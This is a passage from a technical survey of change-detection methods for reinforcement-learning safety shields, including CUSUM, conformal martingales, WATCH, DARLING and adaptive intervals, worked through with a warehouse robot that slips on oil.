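A symbolic model makes the alarm easier to interpret. WorldCloner, the system in Balloch's *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2024), learns rules from experience, such as "the yellow key opens the door". Each rule specifies an action, the range of states in which it applies and its effect. The alarm fires when the same rule fails twice in a row, or when predictions keep failing on consecutive visits to the same state. Balloch chose two failures as a compromise between false alarms and missed changes.

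The tests used small grid worlds in which a different key started to open the door, harmless lava became deadly, or deadly lava became harmless. After the key change, WorldCloner needed 0.98 million steps to relearn the task, compared with 2.25 million for a standard agent without a world model and 0.53 million for DreamerV2, which has a neural world model. These averages over three runs measure the whole system's recovery, not the accuracy of the alarm. When the lava became harmless, WorldCloner took more than 25,000 steps to react, because the old route around the lava still worked and the agent had little incentive to try crossing it.

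In these grid worlds, each action has a fixed effect, so even one broken rule is strong evidence of a change. In the warehouse, the rule "the main lane leads to the dock without a slip" fails on 2% of trips even when the floor is dry. An alarm that requires two slips in a row would go off after an average of 30 trips on the oily floor and, falsely, after an average of 2,550 on the dry one. The CUSUM alarm detects the oil sooner and raises false alarms less often, because it also uses slips that are close together but not consecutive.

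### Disagreement between models

Frauenknecht and colleagues' safety filters use ensemble disagreement, or how far several models' predictions differ, to spot missing data. Unlike prediction error, ensemble disagreement doesn't require the actual next state, so it can give a warning before the agent acts.

For the shortcut, this could prevent the first slip if the models disagree there. Resampling the log isn't enough to make them disagree, since ten clean trips give a slip rate of zero in every resample. But if each model's slip rate is sampled from the posterior under a uniform prior, the standard deviation between models is 0.077 for the shortcut and 0.003 for the main lane.

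After the spill, the figure for the main lane is still 0.003. All the models were trained on the same 2,000 dry trips, so their predictions agree and are all wrong. An alarm based only on disagreement would miss case two. The halting rule in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* would also miss it if the spill leads to states that still look familiar.

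Experiments also support this. Prashant and colleagues tested an older detector, UBOOD, that relies on the agent's own uncertainty. On Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, its AUROC was 0.877 for unfamiliar states but 0.376 for changed physical parameters, which is worse than chance. It also did worse on changed parameters than on unfamiliar states in the other three environments. In a simulated moon landing with nine kinds of fault, Mittag and colleagues measured an average AUROC of 0.720 for ensemble disagreement and 0.874 for PEDM.

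### Comparing the paths that the agent takes

Other detectors need no model of the dynamics. *Detecting Model Drifts in Non-Stationary Environment Using Edit Operation Measures* (Lee and Shim, 2025) treats each episode as a sequence of visited states and measures its Levenshtein distance from a reference sequence, which is the minimum number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one into the other. A t-test then checks whether the average distance has changed.

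Lee and Shim added four levels of noise to the transition probabilities of a five-by-five maze and tested each level under two fixed policies. With 1,000 episodes per condition, a version of the distance that adjusts for sequence length detected all eight changes, and the plain distance detected seven. Neither raised a false alarm when the maze stayed the same.

This result depends on the policy staying fixed. Suppose the robot's normal path is "depot, main lane, dock", and a slip replaces "dock" with "slipped". The average distance from the normal path is about 0.02 in the original log and 0.20 after the spill. When the robot switches to the shortcut, the distance rises to 1.20, of which 1.00 comes from the change of route and 0.20 from the slips. Even if the shortcut were perfectly safe, the distance would be five times as large as after the spill.

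Lee and Shim's other experiment has this problem. They varied gravity in CartPole, a task in which a cart balances a pole, and trained a new policy for each value. They then compared episodes from neighbouring values. Any difference could come from the new gravity, the new policy or both.

The same concern applies, to a lesser degree, to detectors that predict the next state without knowing the action. RIQN uses only past observations, and Prashant and colleagues' autoencoders use only the previous state. If the policy starts choosing a different action in a given state, the next state may look abnormal even though the action's effects are well known. The last column of this table shows which signals have this weakness.

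| Signal | Shortcut with ten trips of data | Oil on the main lane | Switch to a safe lane with plenty of data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction error, given state and action | Rises after slips | Rises after slips | Stays low |
| Ensemble disagreement | Should be high before the first trip | Stays low | Stays low |
| Broken rules | Alarm after repeated slips | Alarm after repeated slips | Rarely an alarm |
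| Prediction error without the action | Can rise at once | Rises after slips | Can rise |
| Edit distance between paths | Rises at once | Rises after slips | Rises |

### How much the detectors have improved

RIQN and PEDM are no longer the best detectors. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) introduced DEXTER, which computes 794 statistical features for each variable over a short window of observations. Aljaafari and colleagues reduced these to two: an average and a measure of how similar the latest observation is to those just before it. Their detector trained in about two seconds, compared with four minutes for PEDM, and beat it in 23 of 24 tests with noise that was correlated over time. But it scored only 0.65 to 0.72 on the severe changes to the Reacher arm. A new policy could also set it off, since it uses observations but not actions.

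*Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) reports the most thorough comparison, covering 15 detectors in six environments with ten policies each. The paper's own detector had the highest average AUROC, 0.958, ahead of PEDM at 0.917 and ensemble disagreement at 0.864. It combines a model that predicts the next state with one that predicts the previous state, but the backward model added no measurable benefit, and the paper recommends leaving it out. As with the robot's slips, accumulating evidence mattered more than a sophisticated score for each step. Averaging the score over the last 20 steps added 0.040 to the AUROC at medium severity.

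These figures are only a rough guide to how well the detectors would catch an oil spill. Three of the four faults in the main comparison corrupt the sensor readings, and the other is a stuck actuator. Sensor faults make the model's inputs look unusual, so ensemble disagreement can detect them more easily than it could detect a spill.

Mittag and colleagues also found a flaw in how researchers had tested detectors. Prediction errors often grow during an episode, so eight of the 15 detectors seemed to find a fault in the later part of normal episodes. Mittag and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing each abnormal step with the same time step in a normal run. Danesh and Fern compared steps before and after a fault within the same run, so their AUROCs may be too high.

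### Alarms that fire when the agent improves

False alarms are common even with the best detectors. When Mittag and colleagues' detector catches 95% of abnormal steps, it also flags 12.8% of normal ones. Their alarm uses a stricter threshold, the 95th percentile of normal scores, but this still produces about 25 false alarms in a normal 500-step episode.

A learning agent would probably cause more false alarms than these benchmarks report, because they test each detector on a fixed policy. A threshold that suits the old policy's states may be too low for the new policy's, even where the model is accurate, because some transitions are harder to predict. If the alarm fires at every policy improvement, operators will ignore it or switch it off. Automatic handover prevents them from ignoring it, but an agent that loses control whenever it tries something new can't learn much.

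Defenders of a single alarm can reply that a missed hazard does far more harm than a needless stop. If it is 100 times as harmful, stopping is worthwhile as long as more than one alarm in 100 is real. But this assumes that the response stays the same after 99 false alarms, which is realistic for an automatic switch but doubtful for a person.

A better reply is that many alarms during learning are correct. When the robot moves to the shortcut and starts to slip, its model is wrong there, and it should stop. The false alarms to worry about come from moves to actions that the model already predicts well. Detectors that take the action into account avoid many of these, while those that compare paths do not. A robust shield would reduce alarms further by keeping the agent out of coverage gaps, so an alarm on an action it allows would be more likely to mean that the transition law has changed.

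## The view that the transition law must be tested on its own

When an alarm goes off for any mismatch, the engineers still don't know whether their data from 2,000 trips on the main lane are out of date. The third view is that the alarm itself should settle that question. Its null hypothesis, the assumption kept until the data contradict it, should be that the transition law is unchanged, no matter how much the distribution of visits has shifted.

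That is also where Wibowo and colleagues draw the line in their definition of a distributional shift.

### A test for one lane

The simplest way to keep the frequency of visits from affecting a test is to test one state-action pair at a time. The outcomes of all future trips on the main lane can be pictured as a deck of cards written in advance, with each trip turning over the next card. The policy determines when the robot turns over a card, but not what is written on it. If the transition law is constant, a test applied to the cards in order therefore has the same false-alarm guarantee, counted in trips on the lane, under every policy, including one that learns from the outcomes.

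CUSUM can serve as such a test. In its classical form, the score for each outcome is a log-likelihood ratio:

g_t = max(0, g_(t−1) + ln[ P₁(s′) / P₀(s′) ]).

P₀ is the probability of the outcome under the old law, and P₁ is its probability under a suspected new one. Suppose the slip rate on the main lane rises from 0.02 to 0.20. A slip then adds ln(0.20/0.02) = 2.30 to the sum, and a clean trip subtracts ln(0.98/0.80) = 0.20. On the oily floor, the average gain per visit is

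0.20 × 2.30 − 0.80 × 0.20 = 0.298.

Under the new law, the alarm's running sum rises by an average of 0.298 nats per visit (a nat is the natural-logarithm counterpart of the bit). This average is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the new law from the old, a standard measure of how quickly two distributions can be told apart from data. The alarm threshold is ln(1000) = 6.91, so the alarm needs about 6.91/0.298 = 23 visits, during which the robot slips about five times. On a dry floor, the sum falls by an average of 0.153 nats per visit, so it keeps returning to zero.

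The threshold also guarantees an average of at least 1,000 visits before a false alarm. The proof uses a separate likelihood ratio starting at each visit and running to the present. If the floor hasn't changed, each ratio has an expected value of 1, so their sum after t visits has an expected value of t. CUSUM raises the alarm only when one of the ratios has reached 1,000, so the sum must be at least 1,000 by then. The expected number of visits before a false alarm is therefore at least 1,000. Saha and Ramdas (2026), in *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection*, use a general version of this argument, which also shows that the probability of a false alarm within the first m visits is at most m/1000. For these slip rates, the true average is over 10,000 visits.

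The likelihood ratio adds a guarantee but is no faster than the earlier alarm on accumulated prediction errors, which took about 19 trips. The calculation also assumes that the engineers know both slip rates. *Inductive Conformal Martingales for Change-Point Detection* (2017) criticises CUSUM for such assumptions because the type of change is usually unknown in practice. If the slip rate rose only to 0.10, the same scores would add 0.048 nats per visit, about a sixth as much. At 0.05, the sum would tend to fall, and the alarm might take a very long time to sound.

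### When the old rate is uncertain

The shortcut shows why the old rate matters more. The point estimate of its slip rate is zero, so the first slip has an infinite likelihood ratio and sets off the alarm. But the true slip rate there was always 0.20, so a test of the transition law should not raise an alarm. To avoid one, the test has to compare new outcomes with old outcomes instead of with an estimate.

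Suppose the robot slips ten times in its next 50 trips. If the law is constant, every ordering of the old and new outcomes is equally likely, so one can calculate the probability that chance alone would put so many slips among the last 50 trips. On the shortcut, where the robot had made ten earlier trips without slipping, that probability is 14%, so the new slips are almost no evidence that the law changed. On the main lane, where it had slipped 40 times in 2,000 earlier trips, the probability is less than one in a million, so the same ten slips are strong evidence of a change.

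That calculation is valid if the data are checked once, after 50 trips, but a monitor checks them after every trip. Saha and Ramdas solve this problem when both the old and the new law are unknown. For each possible constant slip rate, their detector measures the evidence against that rate in the data from each starting point up to the present, and adds these amounts together. It raises an alarm only when the smallest of these totals reaches a threshold A, which means there is enough evidence against every constant rate. For the shortcut, a constant rate of about 0.17 fits both the ten trips without slips and the later slips, so the minimum stays low. For the main lane, no single rate fits 40 slips in 2,000 trips followed by ten in 50, so the minimum rises.

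The average time to a false alarm is again at least A. If the record before the change is long enough, the average delay approaches ln(A) divided by the KL divergence. For the main lane, that is 23 visits, the same as when both rates were known. In simulations, Saha and Ramdas shifted the mean of normally distributed data by one standard deviation after 500 observations. With A = 1,000, their detector took 17.3 observations on average to detect the change, compared with 28.5 for an earlier method and 13.8 for the theoretical benchmark.

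If the change comes too early, no detector can be relied on to find it. Suppose P is the law for the first T observations and Q the law afterwards, and a detector's lifetime probability of a false alarm is at most α under any constant law. Saha and Ramdas prove that

Pr(alarm ever) ≤ [ T × D(P‖Q) + ln 2 ] / ln(1/α),

where D(P‖Q) is the KL divergence of P from Q. Imagine that the shortcut had a slip rate of 0.01 during its ten logged trips and that oil then raised it to 0.20 for good. D(P‖Q) is 0.181, so with α = 0.001 the chance of ever detecting the change is at most 36%. Waiting longer doesn't help, because the later data look just like data from a lane that was always slippery. A coverage gap therefore weakens the test for a dynamics change as well as the model.

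### Betting against an unchanged law

Testing each state-action pair separately suits a small environment, such as a warehouse with two lanes. In a large environment, the agent may visit each pair only a few times, which makes it attractive to test all the data together. Conformal test martingales do this without assuming a particular distribution. *Retrain or not retrain* (2021) explains that they test whether observations are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering is equally probable, by betting that the p-values will not follow the distribution that exchangeable data would produce.

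The method gives each observation a score for how strange it is, such as the difference between the actual and the predicted outcome. The conformal p-value of a new observation is roughly the share of all scores that are at least as high as its own, with ties broken at random. If the data are exchangeable, successive p-values are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. An imaginary bettor starts with a wealth of 1 and bets that they are not. *WATCH*, by Prinster, Han and colleagues, multiplies the wealth after each p-value p by

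h(p) = 1 + ε(p − 0.5),

where ε is −1, 0 or 1. A bet with ε = −1 pays off when p-values are small, which means that observations are strange. Under the null hypothesis, h(p) averages 1, so the wealth is a martingale, a process whose expected next value equals its present one. The probability that the wealth ever reaches c is then at most 1/c. This limit covers the monitor's whole lifetime, however often anyone checks it.

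A standard conformal martingale also reacts to covariate shift. If the robot moves from a lane with few slips to a well-documented lane with more, the scores rise although no law has changed. WATCH corrects for this with weights. In a shield, its input X would be the state-action pair and its outcome Y the next state. Let f(x) be the frequency of an input in the old data and g(x) its frequency now. WATCH estimates the density ratio

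w(x) = g(x) / f(x)

by training a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. When it calculates a p-value, each old observation counts in proportion to this ratio, so the comparison data have the same mix of inputs as the new data. The null hypothesis becomes that the law of Y given X is unchanged and that the estimated ratios are correct.

A second monitor tracks only X. When it detects a shift, the main monitor starts to adapt its weights. If only the main monitor raises an alarm, the diagnosis is a changed relation between input and outcome. If both monitors detect a change, the diagnosis is a covariate shift too extreme for the weights to correct.

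Prinster and colleagues tested WATCH on three tabular datasets, with a lifetime false-alarm limit of 1%. They compared it with a sequential test by Podkopaev and Ramdas that tracks how often a model's prediction intervals miss the true value. The table shows the average delay, over 200 runs, in detecting a change in the relation between input and outcome.

| Dataset | WATCH | Rival test |
|---|---|---|
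| Medical expenditure | 115.8 | 536.6 |
| Bike sharing | 190.0 | 602.5 |
| Superconductors | 173.2 | 802.9 |

The weights don't explain this speed, since an unweighted conformal martingale took 114.8 observations on the medical data. Instead, they reduce needless alarms. When Prinster and colleagues shifted the medical data towards inputs that the model handled well, the standard martingale raised an alarm and WATCH didn't. The advantage in speed also depends on the kind of guarantee. With a limit on the average time between false alarms instead of a lifetime limit, WATCH took 102.1 observations on the medical data and the best rival took 111.3. On the bike data, the rival was slightly faster.

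These bets are slow to detect rare failures because h(p) can't exceed 1.5, however strange the trip. On the main lane, only 2% of old trips were slips, so a new slip has a p-value below about 0.02. A bettor who starts at the spill and always chooses ε = −1 gains about 0.036 nats per trip, and needs about 190 trips and 38 slips to reach a wealth of 1,000, whereas CUSUM needed 23 trips. A betting function equal to 10 for p-values below 0.02 and 0.816 for the rest would also average 1, and evidence would build up as fast as with CUSUM. But to choose that function in advance, the engineers would have to know roughly how an oil spill changes the slip rate.

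The monitor has a different problem on the shortcut. Once the robot takes it on every trip, each of the ten old shortcut trips has a density ratio of 1/(10/2,010) = 201, and each main-lane trip has a ratio of zero. Because WATCH also stops adding to its comparison data once it begins to adapt, it compares every new trip with the same ten clean ones. Each slip gets a p-value below 1/11, and a bettor with ε = −1 reaches 1,000 after about 180 trips, even though the transition law never changed. Prinster and colleagues acknowledge this gap in the guarantee. With fixed comparison data, the monitor also tests whether those data are sufficient. They suggest drawing fresh comparison data for each new observation or starting with a very large set, but neither is possible with only ten shortcut trips in the log. The diagnosis would still be right here, since the X monitor would also have fired.

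### Comparing like with like

An earlier method, from Vovk's *Testing for concept shift online* (2020), needs no density ratios. Vovk studied classification problems in which the label causes the object, as when a writer's intention to write a 7 produces an image of a 7. Label shift is a change in how often each label occurs, and in this setting concept shift is a change in what the objects with a given label look like. To test for concept shift, Vovk built a martingale from p-values that compare each image only with other images of the same digit. To test for label shift, he built a second martingale from scores that depend only on the labels. He proved that the product of the two is a valid martingale for testing exchangeability as a whole, so the total evidence splits exactly into a factor for concept shift and a factor for label shift.

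On 9,298 handwritten digits from the US Postal Service, the best earlier martingale had reached a wealth of more than 10¹⁸. The concept-shift factor reached about 10¹⁰, nearly all of it in the last 2,007 images, which were originally a separate test set. The label-shift factor alone exceeded the earlier martingale's total, and Vovk concluded that label shift by itself could explain the departure from exchangeability. But a concept-shift factor of 10¹⁰ would be extremely unlikely if the digits had kept the same appearance.

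For a shield, the state-action pair takes the place of the label and the next state takes the place of the image. The monitor then compares a slip on the shortcut only with other shortcut trips, including recent ones. After several slips, another is no longer unusual, so the monitor would not keep collecting evidence against an unchanged lane, whereas WATCH does with its fixed comparison set.

### Why a learning agent breaks the guarantees

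The datasets in these experiments did not come from an agent whose actions affected what it saw next. In reinforcement learning, each transition starts in the state where the previous one ended, and the policy may change in response to a slip. But the proofs depend on the order of the data having no such effects.

Earlier versions of *WATCH* had an error on this point. The corrected version adds a condition called bag sufficiency, under which the next observation may depend on which values have occurred but not on their order. Prinster and colleagues give a counterexample with three binary observations. Each p-value is uniform on its own, but an early one helps to predict a later one. A bettor can therefore gain 8.3% on average from the right bet even though the null hypothesis is true, and the 1/c limit no longer holds. The correction doesn't affect their experiments, because their null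 hypothesis for covariate shift assumes independent observations. An agent's transitions, however, generally violate bag sufficiency.

Vovk's method is less restrictive because it allows the labels to follow any pattern, as in an English text where "u" nearly always follows "q". But a slip can affect both the robot's next position and which lane it chooses, whereas the exact shape of a handwritten "q" doesn't affect which letter comes next.

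One solution is to give each state-action pair its own betting game that uses only that pair's outcomes, which the policy can't affect. With K pairs, raising the threshold from c to K × c keeps the total probability of a false alarm below 1/c. The extra evidence needed is modest. For 10,000 pairs and c = 1,000, the threshold rises from 6.9 to 16.1 nats, which takes about 54 visits to reach at the main lane's rate of 0.298 nats per visit. The harder requirement is that all 54 visits must be to the same pair. Oil across the whole floor may affect hundreds of pairs, none of which the robot visits that often.

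Pooled data remain usable if the engineers know how the agent chose its actions. Nair and Janson (2023), in *Randomization Tests for Adaptively Collected Data*, reorder the data many times and compare the reordered versions with the original. In an MDP, they allow only reorderings that preserve the structure of the transitions. If the transition law is constant, the unknown transition probabilities cancel, so each version can be weighted by how likely the policy was to choose its actions given the history in that version. If the robot avoided the shortcut for a week after an early slip, a version in which it avoids the shortcut before any slip gets little weight. The p-value is the total weight of the versions that show at least as much evidence of a change as the real data, and it is exact for any sample size. But the test needs a record of the action probabilities and a fixed amount of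 data, so it suits a periodic audit better than a running alarm. It also loses power when few reorderings have substantial weight.

Other tests handle dependent data but don't test the transition law on its own. *Change Detection of Markov Kernels with Unknown Pre and Post Change Kernel* (2022) compares recent pairs of successive states with pairs from before the change, and gives bounds on false alarms and delay. Applied to the robot's states alone, it would test the policy and the transition law together, so switching lanes could set it off, as with the earlier detectors that ignore actions. *Testing Stationarity and Change Point Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2022) uses historical data to test whether the optimal policy has changed over time. This helps in deciding which data to learn from, but the test could miss a spill that makes a lane unsafe while leaving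 it the most rewarding choice.

### Where the two-monitor diagnosis fails

Density ratios exist only for inputs that occur in the old data. If the robot enters a lane with no logged trips, f(x) is zero and there is no old law to compare with, whatever weights are chosen. Even within the old data's range, the estimated ratio may be wrong. In a synthetic example in *WATCH*, a logistic-regression classifier could not separate the old inputs from the new ones, and the monitor raised an alarm over a covariate shift. It raised no alarm over the same shift when the classifier was a neural network. An alarm can therefore come from a poor classifier rather than a changed floor.

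A dynamics change can also change which states the robot visits, which is a more serious problem for a shield. The example has avoided this so far because each trip is a single step from the depot. Suppose instead that a robot that slips has to back out between the racks before it can continue. This happens on 2% of trips on a dry floor and 20% after the spill. The X monitor fires because the space between the racks gets ten times as many visits, and the main monitor fires because of the slips. WATCH's rule classifies this as extreme covariate shift. The engineers would therefore keep the 2,000 dry trips and collect more data between the racks, although the outdated data are from the main lane.

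Prinster and colleagues tested the diagnosis in scenarios that each contained either a covariate shift or a changed relation between input and outcome, and the rule gave the right answer. In a sequential environment, a large covariate shift is still unlikely when the X monitor raises no alarm, but an alarm provides little evidence about whether the transition law has changed. A separate test on the main lane avoids this problem because it doesn't use data from between the racks.

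### Visiting pairs on purpose

None of these tests can find a dormant change, such as oil on a shortcut that the robot never takes. To find such changes, *DARLING* (Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli, 2026) wraps around any algorithm designed for an environment that doesn't change and inserts probing episodes at regular intervals, in which the agent picks every action at random. The change detectors use only data from these episodes, and the learning algorithm uses none of it.

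DARLING keeps a separate record for each combination of state, action, step within the episode and possible next state. After a probe, it adds a 1 to the record if that next state occurred and a 0 if it didn't. For every possible time of change, a generalised likelihood-ratio test then compares how well the record fits a single rate with how well it fits one rate before that time and another after it. Other records track rewards in the same way. If any test detects a change, DARLING resets the learning algorithm and clears every record. A shield could use the transition records alone, since a change in reward doesn't make an action less safe.

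The theory requires that random actions reach every state, at every step of an episode, with at least some fixed probability p_m, and that changes are far enough apart for the records to fill up. With A actions, each probing episode samples a given combination of state, action and step with probability at least p_m/A. Under these conditions, Gerogiannis and colleagues prove that the total reward lost relative to the best policy for each episode grows at the slowest possible rate, up to logarithmic factors. They also argue strongly against detecting changes through reward alone. In their simplest experimental settings, MASTER, an earlier method that looks for unexpectedly poor performance, would need at least 1.4 × 10¹⁹ episodes before its detector could fire.

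In experiments with ten simulated environments and 50,000 episodes, DARLING earned more reward than all its rivals, including in runs with an average of up to 659 abrupt changes. Nearly all of these runs violated the two conditions, so the method seems to work in more cases than its theory covers. But the experiments did not measure detection delay or accidents.

The probing schedule is a weak point for safety. One version of the warehouse has three states (depot, dock and slipped), two actions and one step per episode. Over 50,000 trips, the formula for the probing frequency gives about one probe in 21,000 trips before the first alarm, far too few to catch a spill. If the engineers choose one in 20 instead, each lane gets one usable observation per 40 trips. Collecting 23 observations of the main lane then takes about 920 trips, during which the robot slips about 180 times. The test would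 need only 23 trips if it also used the robot's ordinary trips, which are valid evidence because the policy doesn't affect what happens once the robot takes a lane. It would be better to test the main lane on every trip and reserve the probes for state-action pairs that the policy rarely or never selects, although a shield would block some of the random actions those probes require.

The table compares how the detectors would respond if the robot moved to the shortcut, where the slip rate has always been 0.20, with how they would respond if oil raised the slip rate on the main lane.

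| Detector | Move to the shortcut, law unchanged | Oil on the main lane | Main limitation for a shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUSUM with point estimates | False alarm at the first slip | Alarm after about 23 visits | Needs the old and new slip rates |
| Saha and Ramdas's detector, one per pair | False alarms rare | Alarm after a similar delay if the old record is long | Weak for pairs with little old data |
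| Standard conformal martingale | Can fire | Alarm | Mixes changes in visits with changes in law |
| *WATCH* | Can fire, with a diagnosis of covariate shift | Alarm, but the wrong diagnosis if slips also move the visits | Needs old data on the same inputs |
| Vovk's method, one game per pair | False alarms rare | Alarm | Needs many visits to each pair |
| Kernel test on states alone | Can fire | Alarm | Tests policy and law together |
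| Nair and Janson's test | Exact false-alarm rate | Finds the change in a later audit | Needs the policy's action probabilities |
| *DARLING* | False alarms rare | Alarm once there are enough probes | Needs random actions |

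## The view that the shield should track the law as it moves

On the fourth view, the shield should keep estimating the current transition law from recent data and update its decisions as the estimate changes. Whether the robot may use the main lane depends on how slippery the floor is now, so the shield can decide this without detecting whether the floor has changed.

A tracking shield responds to both of the robot's cases the same way. Slips raise the estimate for whichever lane the robot is using, until that lane fails the shield's test. Nobody has to choose an alarm threshold or guess the size of the change in advance. Gradual changes are also easier to handle, because every slip raises the estimate a little.

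### Inferring hidden properties from recent motion

Kwon and colleagues study robots whose transition law depends on hidden parameters, such as mass and friction, that vary from one episode to the next. Their model, a function encoder, doesn't estimate these parameters directly. It predicts the next state as a weighted sum,

ŝ′ = b₁g₁(s, a) + b₂g₂(s, a) + … + b_k g_k(s, a).

The functions g are neural networks, trained in advance on 1,000 episodes with different hidden parameters and then frozen. While the robot operates, a least-squares fit to its observed transitions gives the weights b. The fit is quick because there are only a few weights (three in one navigation experiment, five for a running robot). The policy receives the weights as an input, so it can adapt without retraining. In 200 test episodes with parameters outside the training range, the encoder predicted about as accurately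 as networks given the true parameters.

The shield first checks whether the robot is so far from every hazard that no single step could be dangerous. If it isn't, the shield samples several candidate actions from the policy and predicts the next state for each. An action passes if

predicted distance to the nearest hazard > d + 2Γ,

where d is the required distance and Γ is a margin for prediction error. The margin counts twice because the predictions of the robot's position and the hazard's position could both be wrong. The shield picks at random among the best actions that pass, or takes the highest-scoring candidate if none does.

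Adaptive conformal prediction sets Γ from the errors observed so far in the episode, aiming for a margin that the next error exceeds with probability at most δ. If an action passes, the risk of a violation at that step is then at most δ. If no action passes, the proof assumes the worst, a certain violation. Averaged over a long run, the fraction of unsafe steps is therefore at most

δ + ε̄(1 − δ),

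where ε̄ is the average probability that no action passes. With δ = 0.02, the value in the experiments, the bound is 2% if some action always passes and 11.8% if none does on a tenth of steps. Even 2% allows 20 unsafe steps in 1,000.

Kwon and colleagues also change how the agent learns. For each action, they estimate what share of the policy's expected future violations comes from that action and nearby ones, and subtract α times this share from the action's value. The share is always zero for policies that never cause a violation, so the penalty doesn't affect which of them is best.

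The tests used Safe-Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which a simple "Point" robot or a car reaches goals, presses buttons, pushes objects or drives in circles. The table gives the percentage of unsafe steps late in training. The baseline, PPO-Lag, a standard algorithm that penalises violations, was given the hidden parameters. The last two columns use α = 1, and the shield chose among 20 candidate actions.

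| Task | PPO-Lag | With safety-regularised training | With that training and the shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point, goal | 3.35 | 2.79 | 2.75 |
| Point, button | 2.94 | 2.44 | 2.67 |
| Point, push | 1.15 | 0.59 | 0.82 |
| Point, circle | 13.38 | 2.15 | 2.03 |
| Car, goal | 3.36 | 3.60 | 3.43 |
| Car, button | 3.58 | 3.78 | 2.64 |
| Car, push | 1.14 | 0.99 | 1.22 |
| Car, circle | 2.57 | 1.74 | 0.93 |

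The training accounts for most of the improvement. Across the eight tasks, it cuts the average rate from 3.9% to 2.3%, largely because of one task, and the shield cuts it further to 2.1%. With 10 candidates instead of 20, the shield did not improve the rate on average. Kwon and colleagues found that the number of candidates had no consistent effect, which they attribute to large prediction errors that can make an unsafe action look safe. A shield that picks the candidate with the best predicted outcome can exploit the model's errors, just as a learning agent can.

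Five of the rates in the last column exceed 2%. The theorem allows this, since even the highest rate would require only about 1.5% of steps to have no passing action. But rates this high mean that the more attractive version of the bound, with ε̄ = 0, doesn't apply to these experiments.

### A law outside the family

Kwon and colleagues also tested their method on parameters it had not been trained on. In one set of tests, gravity, damping and density ranged from 0.25 to 1.75 times their normal values during training, and from 0.1 to 0.25 or 1.75 to 2.5 times during testing, which also added extra obstacles. The combination of training and shield still gave one of the best trade-offs between reward and violations. In another set, which used a running robot with 14 hidden parameters, the method did better than a baseline that was given all 14.

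These tests change familiar parameters by more than before. A new kind of change is harder to handle because the encoder can only represent weighted sums of its fixed functions. If the new law is such a sum plus a remainder r, more data will improve the weights but will never capture r. For example, an encoder trained on floors of uniform friction may be unable to represent a single oily patch.

The margin Γ provides some protection. When predictions get worse, Γ grows, fewer actions pass and the robot becomes more cautious. But the bound then weakens. If no action passes on half of all steps, the bound allows violations on 51% of all steps. The margin also reflects only errors that have already occurred. If the robot has been driving on dry floor, Γ is still small when the robot reaches the oily patch.

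The proof also assumes that the hidden parameters stay fixed within an episode. In the first 100 steps of each episode, the shield collects errors and works without the margin. The method therefore suits a robot that gets a new load each morning better than one that encounters a spill mid-run.

### Forgetting old trips

The simplest way to track a changing law with a table of counts is to give old observations less weight. *Adaptive Shielding under Uncertainty* (Pranger, Bloem and colleagues, 2020) does this for traffic lights. Its model keeps a count for each state that can follow a pair (s, a). Whenever the pair occurs, the model multiplies all of that pair's counts by a factor λ below 1 and adds 1 to the count of the state that followed, so the total weight of past observations levels off at 1/(1 − λ). The estimated probabilities are the counts divided by their sum.

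In the first experiment, traffic at one crossing shifted after 500 seconds so that 65% of cars came along one road. The shield could overrule a controller that switched the lights every 20 seconds. From second 1,000 on, Pranger and colleagues computed a new shield every 500 seconds. Waiting times were orders of magnitude shorter than with the unshielded controller. The same was true in a simulation of Helsinki in which a blocked highway sent cars through side streets.

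These shields minimise a long-run average of queue imbalance and interference with the controller. They do not enforce a limit on the risk of an accident, and this affects the choice of λ. The traffic experiments used λ = 0.3, which gives the latest observation 70% of the weight. For the warehouse robot, a single slip would raise the estimated slip rate to at least 0.70. The shield would then block the lane, and the estimate would stay that high indefinitely because the robot would collect no more data there.

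The update schedule adds its own delay. If oil spills just after an update and the next one is 500 trips away, the robot slips about 100 times in between. Pranger and colleagues suggest running a change detector such as CUSUM, but only to save computation by skipping needless updates.

### Intervals that give way to new data

A robust shield needs intervals that can follow the law as it changes. PAC intervals are unsuitable because they assume that all the data come from one distribution. In *Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes*, Suilen, Parker and colleagues (2022) instead use linearly updating intervals, which Brorholt and colleagues later chose for their shields.

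Each transition has a probability interval from L to U, together with a minimum strength m and a maximum strength M. The strengths state how many observations the interval is worth. Suppose the agent then uses the state-action pair N more times, and k of those uses lead to the next state in question. The new upper end is

U′ = (nU + k) / (n + N),

and the lower end follows the same formula with L in place of U. If all the observed frequencies are at or below their upper ends, n is M when the upper ends are updated. If any frequency is above its upper end, n is m. The lower ends have the mirror-image rule. Data that contradict the intervals suggest that the old information is wrong, so the rule gives that information less weight. Afterwards, both strengths increase by N.

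When a pair has three or more possible next states, the two ends of an interval can move at different speeds, so the interval can widen again. The robot's trips have only two outcomes, so both ends use the same n, and contradictory data move the interval faster without widening it.

Suilen and colleagues start with an interval from 0.0001 to 0.9999 and strengths of 5 and 10. After the log's 2,000 trips on the main lane, the slip interval runs from 0.020 to 0.025, and the strengths are 2,005 and 2,010. Because the strengths are almost equal, it hardly matters whether new data contradict the interval. After 50 trips on the oily floor with ten slips, the upper end is only 0.029. It reaches the risk limit of 0.10 after about 1,500 trips on the oily floor with 300 slips.

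For changing environments, Suilen and colleagues therefore cap both strengths. With caps of 50 and 100, the same ten slips in 50 trips move the interval to between 0.110 and 0.112, and the shield blocks the lane. The decision is right, but the interval is narrow and far from the true rate of 0.20. Linearly updating intervals converge to the true rate if the law stays fixed and the strengths can keep growing, but they are not guaranteed to contain it after a given number of trips.

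The experiment on changing environments used a chain of 30 states that the agent has to cross. One action moves it forward with probability 0.95 and otherwise sends it back to the start, a second has these probabilities reversed, and a third moves it forward half the time. After between 100 and 100,000 runs, Suilen and colleagues swapped the probabilities, so that the best action became the worst. They compared their method with point estimates and an algorithm called UCRL2, both with comparable caps. Only their method found the best policy both before and after the swap, and it adapted faster with lower caps.

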